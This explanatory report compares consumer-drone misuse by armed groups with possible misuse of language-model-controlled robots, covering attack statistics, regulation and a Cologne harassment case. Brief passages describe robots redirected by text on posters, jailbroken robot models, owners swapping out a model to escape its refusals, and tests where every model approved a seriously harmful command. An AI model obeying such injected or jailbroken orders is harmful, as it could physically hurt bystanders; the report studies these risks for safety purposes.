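# What the Misuse of Consumer Drones Teaches About Misuse of Robots Controlled by Language Models

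## Consumer drones, language-model-controlled robots and the idea of misuse

A consumer drone is a small remotely piloted aircraft, usually with four rotors, sold to the public or to businesses. Hobbyists fly them for fun, and film crews, farmers and surveyors fly them for work. Since the mid-2010s, armed groups and extremists have also used them to watch and attack their opponents. Manufacturers and governments responded with controls, meaning rules or technical features that prevent, limit or trace misuse. Some drones have software that keeps them out of certain places. Governments required owners to register, gave police powers to bring drones down, restricted sales and passed laws against arming drones.

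General-purpose robots, such as four-legged "robot dogs" and humanoids, are now reaching some of the same buyers as consumer drones. Makers sell these mobile machines for many tasks instead of one, and a growing number take instructions in ordinary language through a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Controls on drone misuse have been in force long enough for people to see which of them worked, so their record is the obvious place to look for guidance on robots. How much of it applies depends on how similar these robots are to drones.

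### What made drones easy to fly

Flying a model helicopter used to take months of practice, because the pilot had to correct its drift and tilt constantly. In a consumer drone, a small computer does that job. Motion sensors measure how the aircraft is turning and tilting, and the computer adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second to keep the drone level. If the pilot lets go of the sticks, the drone hovers.

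Satellite positioning lets a drone hold its position against the wind and fly back to where it took off. A camera sends live video to a phone, and the user changes the settings, and often steers, through an app on the same phone. In 2010 the French company Parrot was selling a quadcopter that people flew from an iPhone. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly for less than $1,000. Within a few years, a person with no training could put a steady camera in the air the same day the drone arrived.

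### From a spoken request to a movement

A language-model-controlled robot uses a large language model, or a model descended from one, to turn sensor data and instructions, such as "Take the empty cups to the kitchen," into plans or movements.

1. Instruction. A microphone picks up the sentence and software turns it into text. The robot's software adds what the model will need: a camera image of the room, a list of the things the robot can do, and any standing rules from the maker.
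2. Plan. The model writes out a series of steps, such as walk to the table, find a cup, grasp it, walk to the kitchen, put it down.
3. Motion commands. Other software turns each step into target positions for the joints and then into power for the motors. Even a small humanoid has a lot of joints to coordinate. The research version of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, has between 23 and 43 independent joint movements depending on its fittings, according to an equipment page at MIT.
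4. Sensor feedback. Sensors in the joints and body report what actually happened. A fast loop uses those readings to keep the robot upright, much as the drone's computer keeps it level. A slower loop tells the model whether the step worked, and if the cup slipped, the model can write a new plan.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot safety research group Convergent Robotics, divide the path a little differently, into perceiving, understanding, planning and acting. They argue that a mistake or deliberate manipulation at one stage can spoil every later stage, however well the motors work.

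Two competing designs now connect a person's instruction to a robot's movements. In the older one, the language model only plans. Engineers write or train a fixed set of skills in advance ("walk to", "grasp", "open door"), and the model chooses which to use and in what order. The robot can use only these skills, and a person can read the plan before the robot moves.

The newer design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and words and outputs movements directly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe how it can work like a chatbot. A chatbot produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and a vision-language-action model can predict movements as tokens in the same way. Some recent models work differently. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, has a separate component that generates a short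 run of smooth movement all at once, as Alt and colleagues explain. A vision-language-action model may produce no readable list of steps between the request and the motion, which affects where a safety check can be placed.

A vision-language-action model could in principle produce any movement that the robot's body allows, but it works best on tasks similar to those in its training. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail on unfamiliar handling tasks and perform worse with new objects, instructions and rooms. Their main exception is π0.5, which performs impressively in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They credit both its underlying language model and its training mixture, 97.6% of which came from other robots, web images and hand-labelled examples. If they are right, a better language model does not automatically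 make a robot better at handling objects.

Makers also combine the two designs, with a language model planning and a movement model carrying out each step. Many robots have a handheld controller too, so a robot that can take spoken orders is often being driven by a person, like a drone.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a humanoid robot. The prices in the table come from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s buyer's guide, *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). The guide gives makers' list prices before tax and shipping, except for Digit, whose figure comes from its maker's stock-market listing documents.

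| Robot | Maker | Price | Who can get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Unitree (China) | from $4,900 | Anyone, online |
| G1 | Unitree | $13,500 | Anyone, online |
| H2 | Unitree | $29,900 | Anyone, online |
| X2 Neo | AgiBot (China) | $25,600 | Buyers in countries where AgiBot confirms delivery |
| A2 Lite | AgiBot | $44,560 | Buyers in countries where AgiBot confirms delivery |
| NEO | 1X (US) | $20,000, or $499 a month | US customers, by advance order |
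| Digit | Agility Robotics (US) | about $200,000 | Businesses |
| Figure 03 | Figure AI (US) | none published | Business partners |

Robots are becoming cheaper and easier to buy. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that in June Unitree cut the R1's starting price in China from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 and offered immediate delivery. It adds that the robot's AI handles both voice and camera input. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Unitree Robotics opens first Asia store in Shanghai* (2026) describes families crowding into a city-centre shop that sells the G1, the R1 and the Go2 robot dog.

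Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are in use, and estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, put worldwide shipments at about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee reported more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026), but it may be counting machines that the others leave out. The three commercial estimates are the safer guide because they are fairly close to each other, though many such figures are based on what the robot companies report.

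Growth has been quick by any of these counts. The research firm Omdia put the 2025 total at just over 13,000 humanoids, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint's tally for the first nine months of 2026 passed 38,000, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). These figures are small compared with the number of consumer drones, and they leave out robot dogs.

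Most of these humanoids are used for entertainment, research or collecting training data, not housework. Counterpoint Research found that these uses made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year, while service and guidance jobs, such as working in shops, took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. So the humanoid that a member of the public is most likely to meet belongs to a business and is there to greet or entertain people.

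The robots' abilities are uneven. The Go2 avoids obstacles on its own, shakes hands and turns somersaults, and the G1 dances and boxes, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store*. Digit has the longest record of paid work, but only of one kind. Agility says it has logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites and moved over 100,000 plastic boxes at one warehouse near Atlanta, at around 98% accuracy.

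Ordinary chores are harder for robots than somersaults. A somersault involves little besides the robot's body and a floor, so engineers can simulate and rehearse it thousands of times, while loading a dishwasher involves wet plates, thin glasses and an unfamiliar kitchen. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO has impressive hands but still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores need.

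For now, these robots still depend partly on people. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that remote operators would steer NEO at first, which has raised privacy concerns. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described a robot controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. As of late November, Modern Robotics & A.I. could not confirm that any customer had received a NEO. Battery life is another limit. The research G1, which is 132 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, runs for about two hours on a charge.

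Stabilised flight automated the skilled part of flying a drone, and language models are starting to automate the skilled part of operating a robot. But the comparison needs some care, because early consumer drones were very good at one task, carrying a camera through the air, while the robots on sale today do many things, most of them badly without help. The robots' limited dexterity currently makes misuse harder, but robot companies are working hard to improve it.

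### Misuse, takeover, accident and malfunction

Misuse is the deliberate use of a machine to do harm, whether by its owner or by an outsider. An owner misuses his drone when he flies it over the fence to film the family next door. A takeover is misuse by an outsider who gains access to someone else's machine, such as a stranger who guesses the password to a household's camera and watches the living room.

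Harm can also happen when nobody intends it. In an accident, the machine works as built but still causes harm. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off. In a malfunction, a part fails, as when a drone's motor cuts out and the drone falls onto a parked car.

Perlo and colleagues treat hardware malfunction as one cause of accidental harm, which is reasonable for listing risks. For choosing controls, it helps to separate malfunctions from other accidents. Better parts and a product recall will fix a faulty motor, but they won't help a robot that doesn't understand tilted tables.

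The distinction between misuse and everything else matters even more. Robot safety rules developed around collisions, and Alt and colleagues note that existing standards aim to prevent dangerously forceful impacts, which is why many working robots stand behind fences. Limiting force protects a worker from an arm that swings the wrong way, but it doesn't stop someone from spying through the camera of a robot that is working properly.

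Some cases are hard to classify. Alt and colleagues describe how researchers have redirected robots by putting text on posters and bags in view of their cameras. Takeover is the better label for this, because the outsider steers somebody else's machine, even without logging in to anything. Jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to ignore its safety training, can belong to either form of misuse, since an owner can do it as well as an intruder. When a robot knocks a person down, the incident may look the same from the outside whether the cause was a bad instruction, an intruder, a poor plan or a broken sensor, so an investigator needs records of what the machine received and did to tell which.

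### Where a control can act

There are six points between the factory and the courtroom at which somebody can prevent misuse or respond to it:

- The maker builds the body and writes the software that moves it. It can set limits before the machine ships and change them later with an update.
- The model provider trains the language model and often runs it on its own servers. It can train the model to refuse harmful instructions, and it can cut off a customer. The classic consumer drone has no equivalent.
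- The seller decides what to stock and whom to sell to, within whatever limits governments set on imports and purchases.
- The owner can register the machine, keep its password safe and answer for what it does.
- The people in charge of a place, such as an airport, a stadium or a school, can forbid machines there or watch for them.
- Police and courts can stop a machine in use, find the person behind it and punish them.

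The later sections follow these points, after two that set out what people have actually done with drones and with robots.

The first of these points matters a lot for consumer drones, because one company usually designs the aircraft, writes its flight software and runs its app. With robots, more companies share this work. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, asks who is liable when a home robot injures someone: the hardware manufacturer, the model's developer, the company that combined the two, or the owner who gave a vague command. Ingold finds no settled answer in American law.

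The same division also makes misuse harder to prevent. Unitree sells the R1 as customisable, and Perlo and colleagues note that both Unitree and Physical Intelligence have released open-source resources for other developers to build on. An owner with some skill may be able to replace the model the robot came with, and the original provider's refusals would then have no effect.

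## How armed groups and extremists used consumer drones

Armed groups were flying drones before good consumer models were on sale. Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, flew Iranian-made drones over Israel for surveillance as early as 2004, according to the Australian Lowy Institute's *The ungoverned sky*. In 2006 it launched three armed drones from southern Lebanon, and Israeli fighter jets shot them all down. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, found no earlier armed drone attack by a non-state armed group, meaning an organised group that uses violence and is not part of a government's forces. The next on record came in 2014, when Hezbollah attacked a jihadist rebel group in Syria.

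Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, moved more slowly. It eventually had Iranian help too, and it copied crashed Israeli drones.

A few groups without a state sponsor tried using hobby aircraft. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) is a joint study by the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones. Its earliest case is a 1993 plan by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to use remote-controlled helicopters in a chemical attack. The cult's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway two years later used no aircraft. In 2002 the Colombian military recovered nine model aeroplanes that FARC guerrillas had probably used to smuggle drugs.

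These early efforts stayed small. In *Tussen mogelijkheid en realiteit*, a Leiden University study of drone attacks and plots, Van ’t Land (2026) attributes this to the need for either a friendly government or a capable workshop. Larger-scale use began only in the mid-2010s, as the consumer market grew.

### Islamic State and the shop-bought quadcopter

In 2014, the year it seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, the jihadist group Islamic State used consumer drones to study Tabqa Air Base, a major Syrian military site, before capturing it. From 2015, Kurdish fighters reported Islamic State attacks with drones carrying explosives, and in 2016 the group set up a drone unit.

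Islamic State's drone use peaked in 2017, during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US special operations forces, later recalled a day early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Researchers cited by UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research found 338 reports of Islamic State drone use in Iraq and Syria between September 2016 and February 2018, 262 of which involved offensive action.

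Haugstvedt counted 252 armed drone attacks by non-state groups worldwide in 2017, nearly all of them by Islamic State in defence of Mosul and Raqqa, but only 35 in 2018. Islamic State had lost both cities by the end of 2017. DJI, which made many of the group's drones, also put software limits on flights in the region that year, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the drop in attacks. The loss of the cities is more likely to be the main cause, because most of the attacks had been made to defend them.

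### How the practice spread

Attacks increased again as other groups began carrying them out. Haugstvedt counted 129 in 2019, 105 in 2020, 206 in 2021, 116 in 2022 and 265 in 2023, the highest of any year. The total between 2006 and 2023 was 1,122 attacks, 91.3% of them in the Middle East and North Africa.

The list combines attacks by consumer drones and other drones, though people sometimes quote it as a count of consumer drone attacks. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, account for 431 of the attacks, and Islamic State for 257. The Houthis built a long-range drone programme with Iranian help. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the total, and some of those groups, including Hamas, flew consumer drones.

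Consumer drones played a part in three of the best-known attacks:

- In 2018 two drones carrying explosives failed to kill Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Lowy Institute links the attempt to defectors from the Venezuelan military.
- In 2021 Iraqi insurgents flew drones at the home of the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. The drones got past the guards on the ground, but he survived.
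- On 7 October 2023 more than 100 modified consumer drones took part in the Hamas attack on Israel. Some hit surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response, and others attacked soldiers, first responders and civilians. They supported a ground assault by gunmen, who did most of the killing.

Elsewhere, the practice grew out of local wars and crime. Mexican drug cartels began smuggling with drones on a large scale around 2012, started using them to watch border patrols in 2019 and carried out their first explosive attacks with them in 2020. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ranks Myanmar among the places with the most drone use by non-state armed groups since the military coup of February 2021. Finabel (2026), a European army cooperation body, reports more than 100 cases of drone use by jihadist groups in West Africa since 2023. Islamic State claimed an attack on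 the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, in early 2026.

The counts depend heavily on method. Haugstvedt used news reports, conflict databases and social media, and excluded official Mexican claims that gave no details of date, place or target. This left 22 attacks in Mexico, though the authorities there report far more. Haugstvedt counted only 27 in Myanmar, which seems low given UNIDIR's ranking, but UNIDIR considered all drone use and also covered later years. For 2020, a search of the Global Terrorism Database for the word "drone" finds 65 attacks, while Haugstvedt counted 105.

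Counts of the groups with drones have the same problem. In 2020 a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, found that at least 20 non-state armed groups had obtained drones. The researchers Chávez and Swed later put the number of criminal, insurgent and terrorist organisations with drones at 65. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024) gives "over 65" for April 2024, probably from the same research. The number has clearly grown, but how fast is uncertain, because the figure of 20 was a minimum and part of the increase may come from more thorough counting.

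### Watching, filming, smuggling and attacking

In 2022 and early 2023, UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research asked governments how non-state armed groups had used or tried to use drones, and 21 states answered.

| Use | States reporting it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and surveillance | 10 |
| Disrupting airports, power stations and other infrastructure | 7 |
| Attack | 6 |
| Filming for propaganda | 6 |
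| Smuggling | 6 |
| Helping to aim other weapons | 6 |
| Distracting or disrupting police | 5 |
| Targeted killing | 4 |

Reconnaissance was the most commonly reported use in the survey, and the two organisations conclude that terrorists have mainly used unarmed drones so far. The survey is a rough measure because participation was voluntary, nobody checked the answers, and a state that saw one suspicious flight counts as much as a state that saw hundreds.

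Reconnaissance is very probably the most common use of consumer drones by armed groups and extremists, by a wide margin, although lists of incidents consist mostly of attacks. Offensive action makes up 78% of the reports of Islamic State's drone use, and an attack was the purpose in 25 of the 34 Western incidents that van ’t Land collected. But explosions get into the news, and a drone that watches a building and flies home usually doesn't. One UN peacekeeping mission in Africa was recording an average of 17 drone flights over its facilities every week. At that rate it would record nearly 900 in a year, close to the total number of armed attacks that Haugstvedt found worldwide in 18 years. Nobody knows who flew most of the drones over the mission's facilities, and some may have been harmless.

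Drones have also helped people who did not use them as weapons. The gunman who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had flown a drone to survey his targets. On the border between Mexico and the United States, people smugglers use drones to watch for patrols and avoid them.

Armed groups often film propaganda on the same flights. Islamic State used aerial footage of its attacks in its recruitment videos, and in 2018 a jihadist group in Mali was filming propaganda with consumer drones. Several governments told UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research that other groups watch such footage and copy what they see.

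Smuggling by drone gets less attention, perhaps because its most common form, delivering drugs and phones to prisoners, is so ordinary. Drones occasionally carry more serious cargo. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes an Islamic State cell in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025 that had received weapons by drone from across the border.

About half of the attacks on Haugstvedt's list (50.8%) reached their target. Defenders intercepted 37.3%, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. In the 2020 version of the research, defenders intercepted only 21%. Defences may have improved, but the mix of attackers also changed, with many more Houthi drones flying long distances towards well-defended targets.

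### Plots outside war zones

Drone plots in peaceful countries date back to at least 2007, and for years they failed. HSToday, a US homeland security news site, lists plots that the authorities foiled in Ohio in 2007 and Maryland in 2008. In 2011 US agents arrested a man who planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol with drones.

The best count comes from van ’t Land, who searched newspapers and official statements for incidents between 2010 and 2025 in the European Union and European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The count includes incidents in which a drone was used in an attack or to support one, and plans for either. It excludes ordinary prison smuggling and flights whose purpose nobody could establish, such as the unexplained drones over European airports and military bases.

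That left 34 incidents in 16 years. In 22 of them, the plan never went ahead. Ten of the other 12 got as far as a launch, and four of those launches failed to achieve their purpose, three because the pilot made a mistake. Some of the six successful launches were not drone strikes. In one case, a drone carried a gun into a prison, where an inmate used it to attack others.

Eight of the 34 incidents fell in 2024 and another eight in 2025, nearly half the total in two years. Recent cases include:

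- In November 2024 federal agents arrested a 24-year-old white supremacist over a plan to destroy a power station in Nashville. Lewis (2025), in *Droning On*, traces his interest in such targets to neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram. He later pleaded guilty.
- In May 2025 US prosecutors charged a member of the Michigan National Guard with planning a mass shooting at a military base for Islamic State. Court documents suggest that he had surveyed the base with a DJI drone.
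- In October 2025 Belgian police broke up an alleged plot against the prime minister, Bart De Wever. The suspects included students of cybersecurity and defence studies.
- In November 2025 police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people and found explosives, homemade guns and one armed drone.

The arrests have continued in 2026. In March, Kuwait detained members of an alleged Hezbollah cell that owned at least half a dozen small consumer drones, according to Dass.

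In the plots van ’t Land collected, the authorities prevented attacks because the security services already knew about the people involved, never because a counter-drone system spotted or stopped the aircraft. Many Western countries also regulate explosives and their ingredients tightly, so anyone who tries to obtain them risks attracting attention. Police found explosives or their ingredients in 16 of the 25 cases where the drone was to be the weapon. That fits the idea that the search for explosives gives plotters away, but it also means that many plotters had obtained these materials.

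This record is probably close to complete for successful explosive drone attacks, because in these countries such an attack would be national news. It is certainly incomplete for plots, because police do not announce every case and a person who bought a drone, considered an attack and gave up leaves no trace. Somebody was arrested in 31 of the 34 incidents, so the record is largely a list of cases that the authorities solved. Its count of 22 plans and 12 carried out therefore does not give the failure rate of drone plots in general.

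The record is even weaker for reconnaissance. In the listed cases, no guard or passer-by caught anyone scouting a target in advance. The scouting flights were discovered through the attack or the investigation, so a successful scouting flight would be missing from the list if no attack followed.

The rise since 2024 could partly reflect greater attention, since police now look for drones and journalists mention them. Some plots may also have gone further than they would have without police involvement. In one case, the plotter's supposed accomplices were informants. Van ’t Land could identify the type of drone in only 15 of the 34 incidents, and it was a consumer model in eight of those.

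Still, an increase from about one a year to eight looks too large to be explained by reporting alone. Leiden University's *How realistic is a drone attack in the Netherlands?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reasonably concludes that successful attacks are still rare but becoming more plausible.

### Why armed groups took to drones

The legitimate market for consumer drones matters as much as their low price and ease of flying, which most explanations start with. So many people buy drones for ordinary reasons that a purchase looks innocent. In the UN survey, 14 of the 21 states said that groups had bought, or tried to buy, drones and parts on the commercial market.

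Van ’t Land organises these reasons using the work of Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new technology spreads. People adopt something sooner when it works better than what they already use, suits their habits, looks simple, can be tried cheaply, and they can see it working for others. Consumer drones do well on nearly all of these criteria, and a beginner can practise with one in a public park.

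Imitation may explain more about drone adoption than price does. Drones became cheap for everyone at about the same time, so price can explain why adoption took off in the mid-2010s, but not why some groups adopted drones and others in similar positions did not. Chávez and Swed found that the best statistical predictor of adoption was a connection to another group that already had drones. A third of the states in the UN survey had seen armed groups cooperate to get them.

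The war in Ukraine has also publicly demonstrated the use of drones on a very large scale. *On the Horizon*, a CTC Sentinel article of March 2025, argues that the war's changes to drones keep lowering the barriers for non-state groups. The Lowy Institute reports that extremists with military backgrounds discuss innovations from the war and from drug cartels online. It adds that older tactics also spread from group to group, such as aircraft hijacking, which Peruvian revolutionaries tried in 1931 and many other groups took up decades later.

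Armed groups and extremists quickly adopted consumer drones for watching and filming, but were slower to use them for attacks. The cartels took about eight years to get from smuggling to explosives. Islamic State took about three years to go from scouting an air base to launching large-scale attacks, and it had territory, money and hardly any police to worry about, advantages that a lone extremist in Europe does not have.

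### How much did drones add?

Haugstvedt concludes that, with a few exceptions, drone attacks by armed groups and extremists have not caused mass casualties. The 623 attacks in Haugstvedt's data with an available death toll caused 494 deaths, an average of 0.79 per attack. At least 200 of those deaths came from two attacks, on a military compound in Yemen in 2020 and a military college in Syria in 2023, in which the attackers used missiles as well as drones. Without these two, the average falls to about one death for every two attacks. Many of the remaining attacks also involved rockets or missiles.

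Extremists in peaceful countries can also use a car, a knife or a gun, which takes less skill than an armed drone. Van ’t Land thinks this is one reason why drone attacks have stayed rare in the West. Some attackers also want to be present. A jihadist who hopes to die as a martyr, or a gang that wants witnesses to see a killing, gains little from a weapon that works at a distance. Similarly, Aum Shinrikyo considered using aircraft and then killed people without them. If that is typical, a control that only keeps people from using drones may push them towards simpler methods that are just as deadly.

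But drones are useful for more than killing people. In 18 of the 34 Western incidents, van ’t Land could establish why the plotters wanted a drone, and in all 18 they wanted to get past the security around a guarded target, which is much harder with a car or knife. The attempts to kill Maduro and Kadhimi failed, but each got a weapon near a man whose guards had to think mainly about threats from the ground. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research similarly argue that drones made groups far better at aiming other weapons, filming and smuggling, all of which they could already do.

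The wars provide the strongest evidence against the sceptics. Islamic State's drones nearly stopped an army one day in Mosul, and in October 2023 drones helped to blind Israel's defences at a critical moment. The Lowy Institute also credits drones with an important role in the advance of the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew the Assad government in December 2024, although by then the group had its own drone factories. In January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* calls these the first recorded US deaths from an enemy drone and attributes the attack to the Iraqi militia Kataib Hezbollah.

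So the sceptics have a good case about lone attackers who want to kill as many people as possible, but a poor one about organised groups that already have fighters, because cheap drones gave those groups a view from the air that made everything else they did more effective.

### From first warning to first rule

Islamic State was scouting with drones in 2014, the year after DJI released the Phantom. Governments took longer to respond, and how much longer depends on which date you count from.

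| Rule | What came before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council resolution 2370 (2017), which calls on states to keep weapons, including drones and their parts, from terrorists | Islamic State's first scouting flights, 2014 | 3 years |
| UK Unmanned Aircraft Act (2021), which expanded police powers | Drone sightings that closed Gatwick Airport, 2018 | 3 years |
| US Safer Skies Act (December 2025), which gave state and local police new powers to stop drones | First foiled US plot, 2007 | 18 years |
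| The same act | FBI warning that it was tracking several domestic drone plots, 2022 | 3 years |

The American gap shortens to 11 years if it is measured from the Ohio plot to a narrower law, passed in 2018, that gave some federal agencies powers to bring down drones. Even so, the British government acted faster after an airport closure that hurt nobody than the American government did after several foiled plots to set off explosives. Failed plots put little pressure on lawmakers, and almost all plots before 2024 failed.

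In 2004, two years before Hezbollah's first armed drone attack, Security Council resolution 1540 required states to keep non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the means to deliver them, including unmanned systems. The resolution addressed the most frightening possibility but did not cover ordinary quadcopters.

Export controls also missed consumer drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two agreements under which governments limit exports of sensitive technology, cover drones and parts above certain levels of performance. A European aviation official told UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research that the Wassenaar Arrangement was a pillar against the spread of high-end drone technology, but that anyone could buy a drone in a shop and do a lot of damage with it.

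Later international texts deal with consumer drones directly, but they are voluntary. The Berlin Memorandum of 2019 sets out 26 good practices for governments, and the Security Council's counter-terrorism committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles in December 2023. When UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research published their study in 2024, ten years after Tabqa, there was still no comprehensive binding agreement on keeping drones from non-state armed groups.

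## What misuse of robots has been documented, and how far it resembles drone misuse

Very few crimes involving general-purpose robots have been publicly documented. The clearest case up to December 2026 is an alleged groping in Cologne, Germany, in October. There seems to be no public case of an armed group or extremist attacking anyone with a humanoid or a robot dog. Other crimes may appear in local news reports, or in police files that don't mention the robot, but nothing so far resembles the 265 armed drone attacks that Haugstvedt counted for 2023 alone.

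The short record of robot misuse is only mildly reassuring, because there are still few robots to misuse. Van 't Land found 34 drone attacks and plots in Western countries over 16 years. If those countries had an average of a million consumer drones in use during that time, which is probably too low, there were about two incidents a year per million drones. At that rate, 100,000 robots would produce about one incident every five years, so the absence of robot plots is almost no evidence that robots are safer than drones. Harassment and snooping are much more common than terrorism, so they should appear first.

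### Sorting the risks

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of AI-controlled machines into four groups. Physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm. Informational risks are violations of privacy and the spread of misinformation. Economic risks are lost jobs, growing inequality and the concentration of power among the machines' owners. Social risks include discrimination, unclear legal responsibility, decisions that nobody can explain and unhealthy attachments to robots.

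Most of these risks do not require misuse. For example, a warehouse that replaces its staff with robots is using them as the maker intended. Misuse falls mainly under deliberate harm and privacy, although Perlo and colleagues also imagine a household robot that feeds its owners propaganda and robots that help someone carry out a coup.

This is a good checklist for governments, but it sorts risks by what they damage. The choice of safeguard also depends on who is giving the orders. A password may keep a stranger out of a family's robot, but it won't stop an abusive partner who set it. The table below therefore divides misuse by who controls the robot and what that person does with it. It covers only general-purpose robots.

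| Kind of misuse | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm ordered by the owner | One police investigation, plus laboratory tests | Happened once, if the allegation is true |
| Stalking, spying and domestic abuse | Academic warnings, plus real cases with other devices | Only predicted |
| Takeover of someone else's robot | Security flaws in robots on sale | Shown by researchers |
| Arming by the user | A military experiment and a commercial product | Happened, but in no known crime |

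### The robot in Cologne

On the night of 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks in Cologne and made thrusting movements toward her, according to the police. AsiaOne's *Police seize robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, identifies the suspects as the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a companion aged 19. They allegedly filmed the incident and streamed it online with their own commentary. Police found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it and the suspects' phones. As of mid-October, prosecutors had not charged either of them.

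A police spokesman called the case "new territory". Koebler (2026) objected in *There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot* that men have been harassing women on livestreams for years. Koebler identified the robot as an ordinary Unitree R1, the company's cheapest humanoid. For at least a few weeks, the streamers had been walking it around the city in a false moustache and a gold chain and filming how people reacted when it danced or made thrusting movements, and most of those videos were annoying but legal.

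Koebler is right that the behaviour is old, but the robot added an excuse. In videos of the evening, one of the young men shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, as if it had misbehaved on its own, and people nearby laugh. A drone pilot who flies into somebody can claim to have lost control, but few people would think the drone had wanted to do it. The police later criticised online jokes about the case and warned that the jokes could make things worse for the victim.

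Investigators were trying to find out whether someone had programmed the robot's movements in advance or was steering it live. Either way, a person chose the movements and didn't need a language model to do so, so a model's refusal would have made no difference.

Unlike in most drone misuse, the suspects also stayed close to the machine. They walked beside the robot, so the police could find them the same night, whereas a drone pilot can be streets away. The robot was also there to be filmed, while a misused drone usually does the filming. The streaming made the case easier to investigate and involved a company that doesn't make or sell robots. Twitch, which hosted the stream, temporarily suspended the channel, but by then copies were spreading on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok.

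One unproven case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the first misuse of a cheap humanoid may have had more to do with an audience than with any special ability of the robot.

Laboratory evidence points to a different danger, that the model itself will go along with an owner's harmful order. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robot dogs and driving assistants on the market are vulnerable to jailbreaking because their language models are. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes tests in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. These results concern what a model will accept, but many robots on sale still could not carry out the more complicated orders without help.

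### Stalking, spying and domestic abuse

People already use drones and other devices to stalk. Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) describes a woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, whose fight against a stalking drone led to a conviction and a legal precedent. King's College London researchers based the harmful tasks in their tests partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse, which includes stalking people with tracking tags and spy cameras.

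The literature on robot misuse is explicitly about the future. *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse* (Winkle and Mulvihill, 2024) classifies the ways abusers might use robots, to help designers assess the risk. The University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes the work as "horizon-scanning" and says it deals with coercive control, a pattern of behaviour through which an abuser dominates a partner. The University of Nottingham's *Emerging technologies in domestic scenarios* also connects robots to abuse, by extension from smart-home devices, which an abuser can use to change the temperature and lights in a victim's home or to record the victim. The Nottingham project aims to write design guidelines before home robots become common.

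This prediction has the strongest grounds of any about robot misuse. It requires no advance in robotics, since a robot that can walk from room to room with a working camera is enough. The abuser doesn't have to get past a guard, buy anything suspicious or learn a new skill. Researchers and police have also seen the same pattern with several earlier devices whose makers didn't intend them for abuse.

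Domestic abuse is also the kind of robot misuse that public records are most likely to miss. The University of Nottingham notes that victims often do not report domestic abuse to the police. When they do, an officer may record threats and violence without asking which devices were in the house. Cases in which someone watches a partner through a household robot may therefore never be counted, unlike a drone attack on a power station, which makes national news.

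The danger is limited at present mainly because few households own a robot that could do this. The privacy problem will grow as more households buy robots, because a robot can collect more data than a fixed security camera. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot can move around and carries many kinds of sensor. It can record how the people near it behave, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded, and its maker may use the recordings to train later models.

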